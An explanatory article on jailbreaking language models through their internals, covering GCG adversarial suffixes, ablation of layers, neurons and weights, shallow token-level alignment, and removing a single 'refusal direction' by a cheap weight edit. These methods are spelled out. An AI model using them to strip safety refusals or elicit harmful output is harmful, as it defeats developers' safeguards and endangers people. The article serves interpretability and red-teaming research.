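# Causal attacks on language models: using internal mechanisms to elicit harmful outputs

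## What a jailbreak is and how causes inside a model are tested

A jailbreak is any method that makes a safety-trained language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Most jailbreaks are prompts, made by rewording a request or surrounding it with other text until the model complies. A causal attack is a jailbreak that targets an internal part of the model that experimenters have shown to produce refusal. They show this by changing the part and observing how the output changes. The subject belongs to both computer security and interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, and researchers in both fields want much the same knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists this overlap among the risks of interpretability research, because a published account of how a model refuses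 helps anyone with access to the model write requests that don't trigger the refusal mechanism.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write this as $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$, the probability of the next token given the $n$ tokens so far. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. The first stage of training teaches the model to continue text from the internet, and much of that text is material no company would want its product to write.

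Developers then train the model further to behave as an assistant. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual methods: reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the training; a variant in which an AI model supplies the ratings; and direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. When the training examples include harmful requests, the model often develops a "refusal mechanism", meaning that it identifies a request as harmful and declines. This mechanism emerges as training adjusts billions of numbers until the model gives the right answers. Because nobody designs it, researchers have to find out afterwards where among those numbers the refusal arises.

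Today's chat models are mostly transformers, built as a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez and colleagues write the step from one layer to the next, leaving out some rescaling, as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

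where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream between the layer's two steps. The attention step consists of several attention heads, each of which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each token separately. Because every step only adds, the final vector is the starting vector plus everything that any component has written along the way. That makes a transformer unusually convenient to operate on: an experimenter can take out one contribution and let the rest of the computation proceed.

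A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. They change with every prompt, whereas the weights are fixed after training. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in activation space, each represented by a vector $r$ with the same dimension as the residual stream. The inner product of an activation with $r$ measures how far the activation extends along that direction. A common way to find a candidate direction is to subtract the average activation over harmless requests from the average over harmful ones.

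Single neurons make poorer units, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore also use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation $h$ as a few active features $z$ from a large dictionary $D$. Training minimises

$$\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features. The output is often easy to label, and the labels are tempting. But a feature that looks like "request for something dangerous" to a human reader may play no part in what the model does next, and a good reconstruction of the activation does not guarantee that the dictionary matches the model's own computation.

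### Why a readable signal need not be a cause

The easiest way to look for refusal inside a model is to use a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from activations. If a probe can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, the activations contain information about whether a request is harmful, but this doesn't show that the information causes the model to refuse.

Suppose a model has two slots in its residual stream, A and B. An early layer writes 1 into both slots when a request is harmful and 0 into both when it is harmless. A late layer produces a refusal exactly when B is 1, and no component reads A. A probe trained on A classifies every request correctly, but erasing A does not change which requests the model refuses. Training the probe on more data would not have revealed that A has no effect on refusal, because A and B have the same value on every prompt.

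Real activations have room for many slots like A. In *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, the slides of a research talk, Jin and Harrasse put the warning as "Decodable ≠ used ≠ real". They add that vectors with so many dimensions often let a linear classifier separate even random labels. A standard check for this is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the true labels. This catches a probe that merely fits noise, but it doesn't help with slot A, because the information there is genuine.

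Probes remain useful when the only goal is detection. In one case described by Barez and colleagues, simple linear probes detected the triggered behaviour of deliberately backdoored models with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. An attacker, though, needs to find what causes the refusal. In the invented model, suppressing slot A would disable a monitor that reads A, but the model would still refuse. It would answer if B were suppressed instead, even though the monitor on A would still flag the request.

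### Interventions and what they establish

To tell A from B, the experimenter has to intervene, which means setting an internal quantity by hand and observing how the output changes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator marks the difference in notation. Conditioning on $x=1$ selects the cases in which $x$ happened to be 1. Writing $do(x=1)$ means forcing $x$ to be 1, whatever would normally have determined it. The average causal effect of $x$ on an outcome $y$ is

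$$E[y \mid do(x=1)] - E[y \mid do(x=0)].$$

Suppose half of all requests to the invented model are harmful, and let $y$ be 1 when the model refuses. The model refuses every request where A is 1 and no request where A is 0, so the observed difference in $y$ is 1, the largest possible. Forcing A to either 1 or 0 leaves the refusal rate at one half, so the average causal effect of A is 0, while that of B is 1.

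Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK* (security researchers' shorthand for "systematization of knowledge"), fit the transformer into this scheme as a structural causal model, in which each variable is computed by a fixed function from other variables and outside inputs. Each layer is a variable, and influence runs only from lower layers to higher ones. Language models are also much easier to experiment on than patients or economies, because one can run the same prompt twice with a single number changed and everything else identical.

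**Ablation** is an intervention that removes a component or a direction. The experimenter sets a neuron to zero, skips a layer, or replaces an activation with its average. To remove a direction $r$, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top r}{\|r\|^2}\, r.$$

If refusal disappears, the component was necessary for refusal on those prompts. Zhao and colleagues tried this on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024, with 500 harmful requests that the unmodified models always refused. Skipping a run of consecutive layers produced harmful answers to between 91.4% and 92.8% of the requests. Zeroing the neurons that best predicted the safety outcome did so for 46.8% to 57.8%. The gap is smaller than it looks because the layer test counted a success if skipping any run of layers worked, which gave each request many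 tries, while the neuron test made one fixed change.

A failed ablation is harder to interpret than a successful one. If we change the invented model so that it refuses when either A or B is 1, erasing A on harmful requests still changes nothing, because B is enough to cause refusal. Yet A now affects refusal, since writing a 1 into A makes the model refuse a harmless request. A's average causal effect over all requests is one half. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that unchanged behaviour after a deletion does not show that the model ignored the deleted information, since a redundant copy or another pathway may have preserved the behaviour. A successful ablation can also mislead, because zeroing a component can put the model into a state that no real prompt would produce. If the model stops refusing because it is damaged, the result tells us little about refusal. As controls,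 the survey recommends ablating an equal number of random components and measuring what happens to unrelated behaviours.

**Activation patching** avoids some of this by using values the model really computes. The experimenter runs the model on two matched prompts, say a harmful request and a harmless twin, and replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from the other. With $M$ for some score of the output, such as the probability of a refusal, the effect of patching component $S$ on prompt $x$ is

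$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})),$$

where the second term comes from the patched run. Copying from the harmless run into the harmful one tests whether refusal depends on the component. Copying the other way tests whether the component can bring refusal about by itself. A stricter test of sufficiency keeps the component and replaces everything else, and few explanations pass it cleanly: by the survey's account, the set of parts that researchers identify typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. The result also holds only for the prompts, layer and token position that the experimenter chose.

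An experimenter can also add a direction instead of removing one. Zhao and colleagues pushed activations on harmful requests towards the average activation for harmless ones, at every layer and by half the activation's length. The three models then answered 92.8% to 96.0% of the harmful requests. This is strong evidence that the push influences refusal, but weaker evidence about the mechanism, because such a large push may change many features at once. The experiment also doesn't show whether a single direction normally controls refusal, which was the main question in the 2024 work.

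**Causal mediation analysis** starts from the input's effect on the output and measures how much of it passes through a given component. The change of prompt is the treatment and the component is the mediator. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, applied it to six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, using pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that differ in a few keywords. Their indirect effect for a component $M$ is

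$$IE(M) = |P_{hf} - P_{hl}| - |P^{*}_{hf}(M) - P_{hl}|.$$

$P_{hf}$ and $P_{hl}$ are the next-token probabilities after the harmful and the harmless prompt. $P^{*}_{hf}(M)$ gives the probabilities for the harmful prompt when the component's activation is replaced with the one from the harmless run. The bars denote the sum of the differences over the whole vocabulary. A positive value means the swap moved the output towards the harmless run. Values were positive for the late layers (mainly through their MLPs), near zero for the middle layers, and negative for the final layer.

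Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful generation arises in the late layers, but it is unclear whether their numbers support this. In a model that refuses, the harmful prompt leads to the opening of a refusal, so a positive effect may locate the source of the refusal as easily as the source of harmful content. By the equation for the residual stream, swapping the whole stream at every token would reproduce the harmless run exactly at any depth, so the values near zero in the middle layers suggest that the swap covered less than that. Zhao and colleagues removed layers from Llama 2 and found the effect concentrated in layers 2 to 12, with almost none in the later ones. The two results can both be correct, because removing an early layer deprives all later layers of what it computes, while a swap near the output acts on a decision the model has largely made. The layers in which safety appears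 to be located therefore depend on the intervention used.

### Three forms of causal attack

Zhao and colleagues use "causality-guided attacks" broadly, including jailbreaks that exploit conflicts between training objectives without targeting any specific part of the model. In the narrower sense, a causal attack requires a target inside the model and an intervention showing that the target affects refusal. Such an attack can take one of three forms, which require very different levels of access.

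The most direct attack is to change activations during a run. The attacker makes the same intervention an experimenter would, such as subtracting a direction at each token, and keeps the model's answer. The attacker needs white-box access, which is the ability to read and change a model's weights and internal activity, for as long as the model is answering. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access, but a customer who sends text to a company's server does not.

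A weight edit makes the change permanent. The attacker disables the target component by altering the model's parameters, without further training. The attacker needs white-box access only once, and the result is an ordinary model file that other people can run without knowing how it was made.

In the remaining form, the attacker searches for a prompt that produces the internal change. The search requires white-box access to some model, so that the attacker can see how each candidate prompt affects the internal target. The finished prompt is only text, and anyone can send it to a hosted model. Whether it works there depends on transfer, meaning whether the hosted model refuses by a similar enough mechanism. A company that keeps its weights secret is therefore protected from the other two forms but can still be attacked with this one.

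### GCG, an attack on the output alone

Researchers compare such prompt searches with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG looks for an adversarial suffix, a string that makes the model comply when added to a request. Its objective mentions nothing inside the model. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}),$$

where $x_{1:n}$ is the prompt with its suffix and $x^{\star}$ is a target opening of $H$ tokens in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. The bet is that a model which has begun by agreeing will carry on. Zou and colleagues had reasons for choosing this target. A full harmful answer would be too specific, since many answers would do. A single word of agreement would be too loose, since a suffix could obtain it by changing the subject.

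Tokens are discrete, so the search cannot adjust them gradually. GCG uses the gradient, the rate at which the loss would change with each input, to guess which replacements at each position might lower the loss. It then computes the exact loss for a random sample of those replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. Computing the gradient involves working back through every layer, so the search requires white-box access even though the objective concerns only the output. A successful suffix presumably affects the refusal mechanism, but GCG neither measures nor targets that effect.

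On Vicuna, an open model, the method elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. Suffixes found on open models also transferred to commercial ones, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. Those models are long out of date, and later work has found the suffixes fragile. When Zhao and colleagues replaced one token at a time with padding in successful GCG prompts, only 24% to 30% of the prompts still worked whichever token was replaced, compared with 64% to 72% for AutoDAN, an attack that produces fluent prose.

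### How researchers judge success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which a judge rates the attack as successful. Many studies draw their requests from AdvBench, a set of explicitly harmful instructions released with GCG. HarmBench is broader, with 510 behaviours (400 in text and 110 that involve an image) in categories that range from cybercrime and chemical weapons to copyright violation and misinformation. Mazeika and colleagues built it after finding at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier papers. Under the older scoring rules, changing the allowed length of a model's answer could change the success rate by up to 30%.

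Early judges were crude. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) uses a rule from Zou and colleagues that counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of stock phrases, mostly apologies and statements of inability. Under this rule, gibberish or a polite answer to a different question also counts as a success. HarmBench uses a trained classifier instead, and Mazeika and colleagues tested candidate classifiers on difficult cases, such as random harmless paragraphs and answers that begin with a refusal and then comply.

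*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) also requires the answer to be of some use. Its judge scores both the model's willingness and the quality of the information, because jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable. This matters particularly for causal attacks, because a clumsy intervention can remove much of the model's competence along with the refusal. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judging methods, all run on the same underlying model, against human labels. StrongREJECT and JADES, which splits a request into smaller criteria and scores each, agreed most closely with the human labels. Methods that ask for a single overall verdict did worse.

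Even so, Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, checked language-model judges against 6,442 human-verified answers to adversarial prompts and found them on average only slightly better than chance. The choice of scoring method can also greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored attacks that translate requests into less common languages. The success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching and 2.7% by a judge following StrongREJECT's instructions.

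## 2023 to early 2024: refusal traced to a few layers, neurons and opening words

In early 2023 users of ChatGPT were sharing jailbreaks on social media, but nobody had a systematic explanation of why they worked. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that safety training fails in two ways, one of which they called competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set the first two aims against the third. For example, an attacker might ask for an answer that opens with eager agreement. Training rewards the model for following this harmless-looking instruction, and a refusal is very unlikely text after such an opening.

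They called the other "mismatched generalisation", meaning that a model's abilities extend further than its safety training. A large model can read a request in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits, but its safety training probably included no refusals of encoded requests.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. GPT-4 answered 22% of them when asked to start with an agreeable opening, and 6% when asked to start with a neutral greeting instead. It answered 25% when given rules against the usual phrases of refusal, and none when those rules were reversed. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded, both on GPT-4 and on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Greater ability also brought new weaknesses. The Base64 attack, for example, failed on the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo because that model mostly couldn't understand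 Base64.

Those models are no longer in use, but researchers still use the explanation, as in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026). Wei and colleagues could not look inside commercial models, so their evidence came entirely from prompts and answers. They conceded that this was only "indirect confirmation" and asked whether others could find the effects of safety training in a model's internals. If safety training has failed to generalise, a jailbroken model should not internally represent the request as harmful, whereas if objectives compete, it should do so and answer anyway.

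### Harm that the model registers and ignores

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) ran Vicuna-13B on 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions, subtracted the activations in pairs, and extracted the main direction along which the differences varied. An instruction's position along that direction predicted whether it was harmful with over 90% accuracy on new examples. The accuracy stayed above 90% when they added jailbreaks to the instructions, even though a handwritten jailbreak defeated Vicuna's refusals about half the time and a GCG suffix did so in most cases. At least for these two jailbreaks, the model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, which fits competing objectives better than mismatched generalisation.

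Zou and colleagues also tested whether the harmfulness signal affects refusal, since being able to read a signal does not show that it has any effect. When they amplified it while Vicuna was running, the model's refusal rate under the GCG suffix rose from 16% to 83%, but the share of plain harmless requests it followed fell from 94% to 88%. Amplifying the signal can therefore cause refusal. They did not report what happens when the signal is removed, so the experiment does not show whether refusal normally depends on it.

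In another experiment in the same work, Zou and colleagues extracted directions for emotions from Llama-2-13B-chat and added them to its activations. Adding "happiness" raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 100%, while adding "sadness" changed nothing. A direction for happiness is unlikely to be the refusal mechanism itself. Such results are therefore easy to misread, because an intervention that abolishes refusal may act on it only indirectly.

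### Skipping layers one at a time

Zhao, Li and Sun (2023), in *Causality Analysis for Evaluating the Security of Large Language Models*, looked for the part of the model that does the refusing. Their framework, CASPER, skips one layer at a time by passing the previous layer's output straight through, and measures how much the model's output scores change:

$$\mathrm{AIE}_\ell = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left| N(x_i) - M_\ell(x_i) \right|.$$

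Here $N(x_i)$ is the normal output for prompt $x_i$, $M_\ell(x_i)$ is the output with layer $\ell$ skipped, and $m$ is the number of prompts. The study used 25 harmless prompts, 25 harmful ones and 25 with adversarial suffixes. In Llama-2-13B, one early layer, layer 3, stood out sharply from the rest on harmful prompts. Kurtosis, which rises when a few values lie far from the others, averaged 35.6 for harmful prompts, 6.6 for harmless ones and 3.2 for those with suffixes.

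Zhao and colleagues concluded that safety training had overfitted an early layer to familiar kinds of harmful prompt, and that jailbreaks work because they are unfamiliar. Their attack based on this idea adds an emoji version of the request before the original, then runs a suffix search. It succeeded on 52% of requests to Llama-2-13B, compared with 34% for GCG.

Their examples support the overfitting explanation less well than the attack does. With layer 3 skipped, Llama-2-13B still refused the harmful request, although the score of its first token fell from above 0.99 to 0.37. If layer 3 only detected harm, skipping it should make the model treat harmful requests as harmless, but the model also refused to name the largest planet in the solar system. Layer 1 was the most influential layer in Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-13B, and skipping it reduced their output to a string of repeated digits.

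Part of the trouble comes from the formula, which takes an absolute difference. Any layer whose removal changes the output therefore gets a high score, whether the model then complies, refuses in other words or breaks down. The model's confidence may also distort the scores. On harmful prompts it gave its first words a probability of about 99%, and small disturbances barely change such a confident output. A single damaging layer would then stand out more than it does on an ordinary question.

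CASPER's most striking result concerns a single neuron, here meaning one position in a layer's output vector. Cutting neuron 2100 in Llama-2-13B to less than half its normal value made the model produce gibberish. At about 50% to 70% of its normal value, the model gave a stock refusal, and above 70% the output didn't change. Zhao and colleagues could not say what the neuron was for. It has a large causal effect on answers to harmful requests, but apparently because the whole model depends on it.

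### Removing refusal and keeping competence

To find parts that serve refusal and little else, one has to measure both. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, a different team from the one behind *Jailbroken*, did so in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models. One of their methods scores each weight $W_{ij}$ by

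$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_x\left| W_{ij} \cdot \nabla_{W_{ij}} \mathcal{L}(x) \right|,$$

which uses the gradient to estimate how much the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on a given answer would change if the weight were zero. They computed the score once on refusals and once on ordinary helpful answers. From the weights that ranked highest for refusals, they then struck out those that also ranked high for ordinary answers. Confusingly, they call the remainder "safety-critical neurons", although each is a single weight.

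The striking-out was essential. Zeroing the top-ranked refusal weights without it ended refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model, but also cut average accuracy on six standard tests from 0.58 to about 0.35. With it, removing less than 3% of the weights brought the attack success rate close to 100% and kept accuracy above 0.5. In a model of this size, 3% is about 200 million weights.

Wei and colleagues also worked with ranks, the simple components into which one can decompose a weight matrix. They subtracted from each matrix $W$ the piece

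$$\Delta W = (I - \Pi^u)\,\Pi^s W,$$

where $\Pi^s$ keeps the output directions that matter most for refusals and $I - \Pi^u$ deletes whatever ordinary answers need as well. An edit covering under 2.5% of the ranks was enough. In one setting the model answered 71% of harmful requests under normal use and 97% with adversarial suffixes, and accuracy stayed at 0.58. The result is an early example of a weight edit that removes refusal at almost no measured cost. The success rates come from the old keyword rule, so they measure lost refusals better than they measure harmful help.

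Two further experiments limit what one can conclude about where refusal is located. Over half of the attention heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with more than 95% accuracy, yet removing the best of them was less effective at ending refusal than removing the selected weights. Wei and colleagues also froze the safety-critical weights and then fine-tuned the model on harmless examples, which is known to weaken refusal. After 50 examples, the attack success rate was 91% with nothing frozen and 85% with two thirds of the weights frozen. They suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism, in which case protecting the weights responsible for refusal does not guarantee that the model will keep refusing.

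### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked for refusal in the answer instead of the network. They took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared, token by token, what a safety-trained model and its base model (the version before that training) would predict next:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

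This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions after request $x$ and the first $k-1$ tokens of answer $y$. For Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, it was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. After those tokens, the safety-trained model continued a harmful answer much as the base model would.

Forcing a model's opening words is itself an intervention, and it can push the model toward either refusal or harmful compliance. Base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when Qi and colleagues started its answers with refusal phrases, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%. When they started the chat model's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful one, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, rising to 56.1% with twenty tokens. This is also why GCG can succeed by optimizing only for an agreeable opening.

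Their explanation starts from the probability of a harmful answer $h$, which is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Training can bring the product to zero by making the first token $h_1$ impossible, without changing the probabilities of the later tokens. People who write example answers rarely begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't train this behavior either, because a model that always refuses from the first word never produces later harmful text that could be rated low. Qi and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B-chat further on artificial answers that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal. The success rate of the five-token attack fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and GCG's on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%.

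Later work has narrowed the claim. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged training order suppresses unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training at positions 20 to 100, so shallowness depends on the training recipe. A model can also still represent harm internally when the effect on its output is shallow. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signal of harm grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, if one inserts the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn and reads the activations there.

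### Where the figure of 1 to 2% comes from

In December 2025 Zhao and two colleagues, who developed CASPER, published a systematisation that places safety in layers 2 to 12 and in 1–2% of neurons. They intervened on Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and give the detailed distribution for Llama-2-7B in the main text and for the other two in an appendix. A layer's score is the share of harmful prompts for which removing at least one run of consecutive layers that includes it produces a harmful answer. Layer 2 of Llama-2-7B scored highest, at about 0.76. Because the method removes neighbouring layers together, part of a layer's score can come from the layer next to it.

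The neuron figure rests on a shortcut. Measuring each neuron's causal effect would mean zeroing every neuron in turn and rerunning every prompt, which is too expensive. Zhao and colleagues instead trained a classifier at each layer to predict the safety outcome from the activations $h_i$:

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i h_i + b\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. They treated the size of the weight $w_i$ as a sign of neuron $i$'s causal influence and selected neurons whose weight had a z-score (its distance from zero in standard deviations) above 2.5 in either direction.

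This classifier is a probe, so a neuron can have a large weight in it even if no later part of the model uses that neuron. The only causal evidence comes from the next step, in which they zeroed all the selected neurons together and about half of the harmful requests got through. That result doesn't show the effect of any single neuron. The size of the group is even less informative, because about 1.2% of any normal distribution lies more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, whatever is being measured. In the two layers they plot, the selected shares were 1.88% and 0.88%, one above that value and one below.

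They also restricted the interventions to parts of Llama-2-7B. The table gives the attack success rate when they zeroed the selected neurons and when they pushed activations towards those of harmless requests.

| Layers changed | Neurons zeroed | Activations pushed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46.8% | 92.8% |
| 2–8 | 10.8% | 66.8% |
| 12–18 | 8.0% | 58.4% |
| 22–28 | 0.4% | 54.8% |

In the neuron results, deletion did the most damage in the early and middle layers. The push still worked on more than half of the requests when confined to late layers, so refusals can be overturned there too.

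These figures compare the model before and after the change, but not with a model in which an equally large random set of neurons was changed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroBreak*, object more generally that selecting neurons by a threshold cannot explain why they matter, and try to separate neurons that cause failures from those that merely accompany them. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) includes the random control for another model, Qwen3-4B. Ablating 50 selected neurons cut the gap between the model's scores for refusing and agreeing by 64%, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reports the same contrast across languages. So small groups of neurons with a specific effect on refusal do exist, but the 1–2% figure is poor evidence for them.

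### A thin addition to a capable model?

By early 2024 the results seemed to fit a single account, in which pretraining produces a capable model and safety training adds a thin, removable layer of refusal. Wei and colleagues suggested that the sparsity of safety-critical weights might explain why refusal breaks so easily. Qi and colleagues related their finding to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns nearly all its abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it how to present them. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) still describes refusal as a gate over a capable model. It reports that ablating 0.1% of MLP activations cut the refusal rate from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 86% to 18% in Llama-3.1-70B.

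The word "addition" is the least supported part of this description. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) cites 2024 work that found safety neurons already present in base models, which would mean that safety training adjusts neurons formed during pretraining.

The early studies also gave little evidence that models gave useful answers once they stopped refusing. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation*, the Llama models' refusal rates fell by 37 to 68 percentage points, but their scores on StrongREJECT, which also scores the content of the answer, rose by only 6% on average. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of ten models that handle both images and text, suggests that ablation may remove the decision to refuse or only its usual phrasing. In some of the ten, mainly the stock phrases disappeared, which a keyword judge would count as a successful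 attack.

The studies also covered a narrow range of models, mostly Llama 2 and its relatives, because few openly available models had strong safety training. Nobody had yet shown, across many models, that removing a single internal component stops refusal and that adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests.

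## 2024: one direction that switches refusal on and off

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction in the residual stream, which they call the refusal direction. Removing it stopped most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), and their developers had not all used the same kind of safety training.

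The project began as a search for the circuit of attention heads and neurons that turns a harmful request into a refusal. Activation patching produced a rough outline of a circuit but little insight, so the team switched from studying components to studying directions in the model's activations. They hypothesized that many different harmful requests lead the model to write the same signal into the residual stream, and that later layers produce a refusal whenever that signal is present. If so, an experimenter can control refusals without knowing which heads write the signal or which components read it.

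### From two averages to one vector

To find the direction, Arditi and colleagues used a simple technique called difference in means. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x_i^{(\ell)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{t \in N} x_i^{(\ell)}(t).$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful instructions, $N$ is the set of harmless ones, and $x_i^{(\ell)}(t)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $i$ when the model reads instruction $t$. Averaging largely cancels variation within each group, such as topic, and leaves the differences between the groups, which can include more than harm. If the harmful instructions were also shorter, for example, the vector would partly encode length.

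The candidate vectors come from the few tokens between the end of the request and the start of the answer. These tokens are part of the fixed template that surrounds every request to a chat model, and the model has processed the whole request by the time it reaches them. Each combination of layer and token position gives one vector, so a model with 32 layers and five of these tokens has 160 candidates.

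The team chose among the candidates by their causal effect. On a separate set of instructions, they removed each candidate in turn and measured how likely the model still was to open its answer as a refusal. Their score was the log-odds

$$\log \frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}},$$

where $P_{\text{refusal}}$ is the total probability of the first tokens typical of that model's refusals. The candidate that lowered the score most on harmful instructions won, provided it met three conditions. Adding it on harmless instructions had to make a refusal the likelier opening. Removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged. And it could not come from the last fifth of the layers. So close to the output, a direction may encode little more than the word "I", with which many refusals begin, and removing it would only stop the model from writing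 that word.

A large difference between two averages shows only that a signal is readable, but this selection step also discards candidates whose removal has no effect. The winning vector had therefore already passed small versions of both tests the team later reported. Those tests used new instructions, so they show that the effect carries over to new requests. The more surprising result may be that all 13 models had a qualifying candidate.

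Researchers still use the technique on newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and checks the resulting directions by adding and removing them.

### Removing the direction from activations or from weights

Let $r$ now be the chosen vector, scaled to length 1. The formula for removing a direction from an activation $x$ then simplifies to

$$x' = x - r(r \cdot x).$$

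If $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (5, 5)$, the inner product $r \cdot x$ is $3 + 4 = 7$, so $x$ extends 7 units along $r$. Subtracting $7r = (4.2, 5.6)$ leaves $x' = (0.8, -0.6)$. The inner product of $x'$ with $r$ is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, so nothing along $r$ is left. Little of $x$ remains in this example because it has only two dimensions. The residual stream of Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, and the operation affects only one.

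The amount subtracted depends on the activation, so removal is gentler than pushing every activation a fixed distance away from refusal. Suppose a harmless request produces the activation $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along $r$. Removal leaves it unchanged, but a fixed push of $-7r$ would move it to $(-3.4, -6.2)$, a point that activations may never reach in normal use. For most harmless prompts, the component along the refusal direction was close to zero. Arditi and colleagues also tried fixed pushes and found that they damaged the model's ordinary text more.

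Directional ablation removes the refusal direction at every token and every layer. If it were removed at only one layer, a later component could add it back. In practice, a narrow band of layers accounts for most of the effect, and removing the direction everywhere is mainly a simple way to cover that band.

The same result is available as a weight edit. Every component that writes to the residual stream does so through a matrix $W$, which turns the component's internal vector $a$ into an output $Wa$. Replace the matrix with

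$$W' = W - r r^\top W.$$

The new output is $W'a = Wa - r(r \cdot Wa)$, which is the old output with its part along $r$ removed. Once every matrix that writes to the stream has this form, including the one that supplies each token's starting vector, and any constants that components add to their outputs have had their part along $r$ removed too, no component can write along $r$. The stream is the sum of what the components write, so it has no part along $r$.

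Removing $r$ from a sum gives the same result as removing it from each part. In the example, suppose two components write $(3, 1)$ and $(2, 4)$, which add up to $(5, 5)$. Removing $r$ from each gives $(1.44, -1.08)$ and $(-0.64, 0.48)$, which add up to $(0.8, -0.6)$, the same answer as before. In a real model, the second component reads what the first has written, so changing the first also affects the second, but the effect is the same under both methods. Both start from the same vector, so the first component reads the same input and adds the same output in each, and this continues up the stack. The edited model therefore behaves like the original under directional ablation, apart from rounding.

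This edit lowers the rank of each matrix by at most one, whereas the low-rank edits that Wei, Huang and colleagues published a few months earlier altered many ranks in each matrix. It also needs no gradients or examples of harmful answers, and the computing costs less than five dollars for a 70-billion-parameter model.

### The tests on harmful and harmless requests

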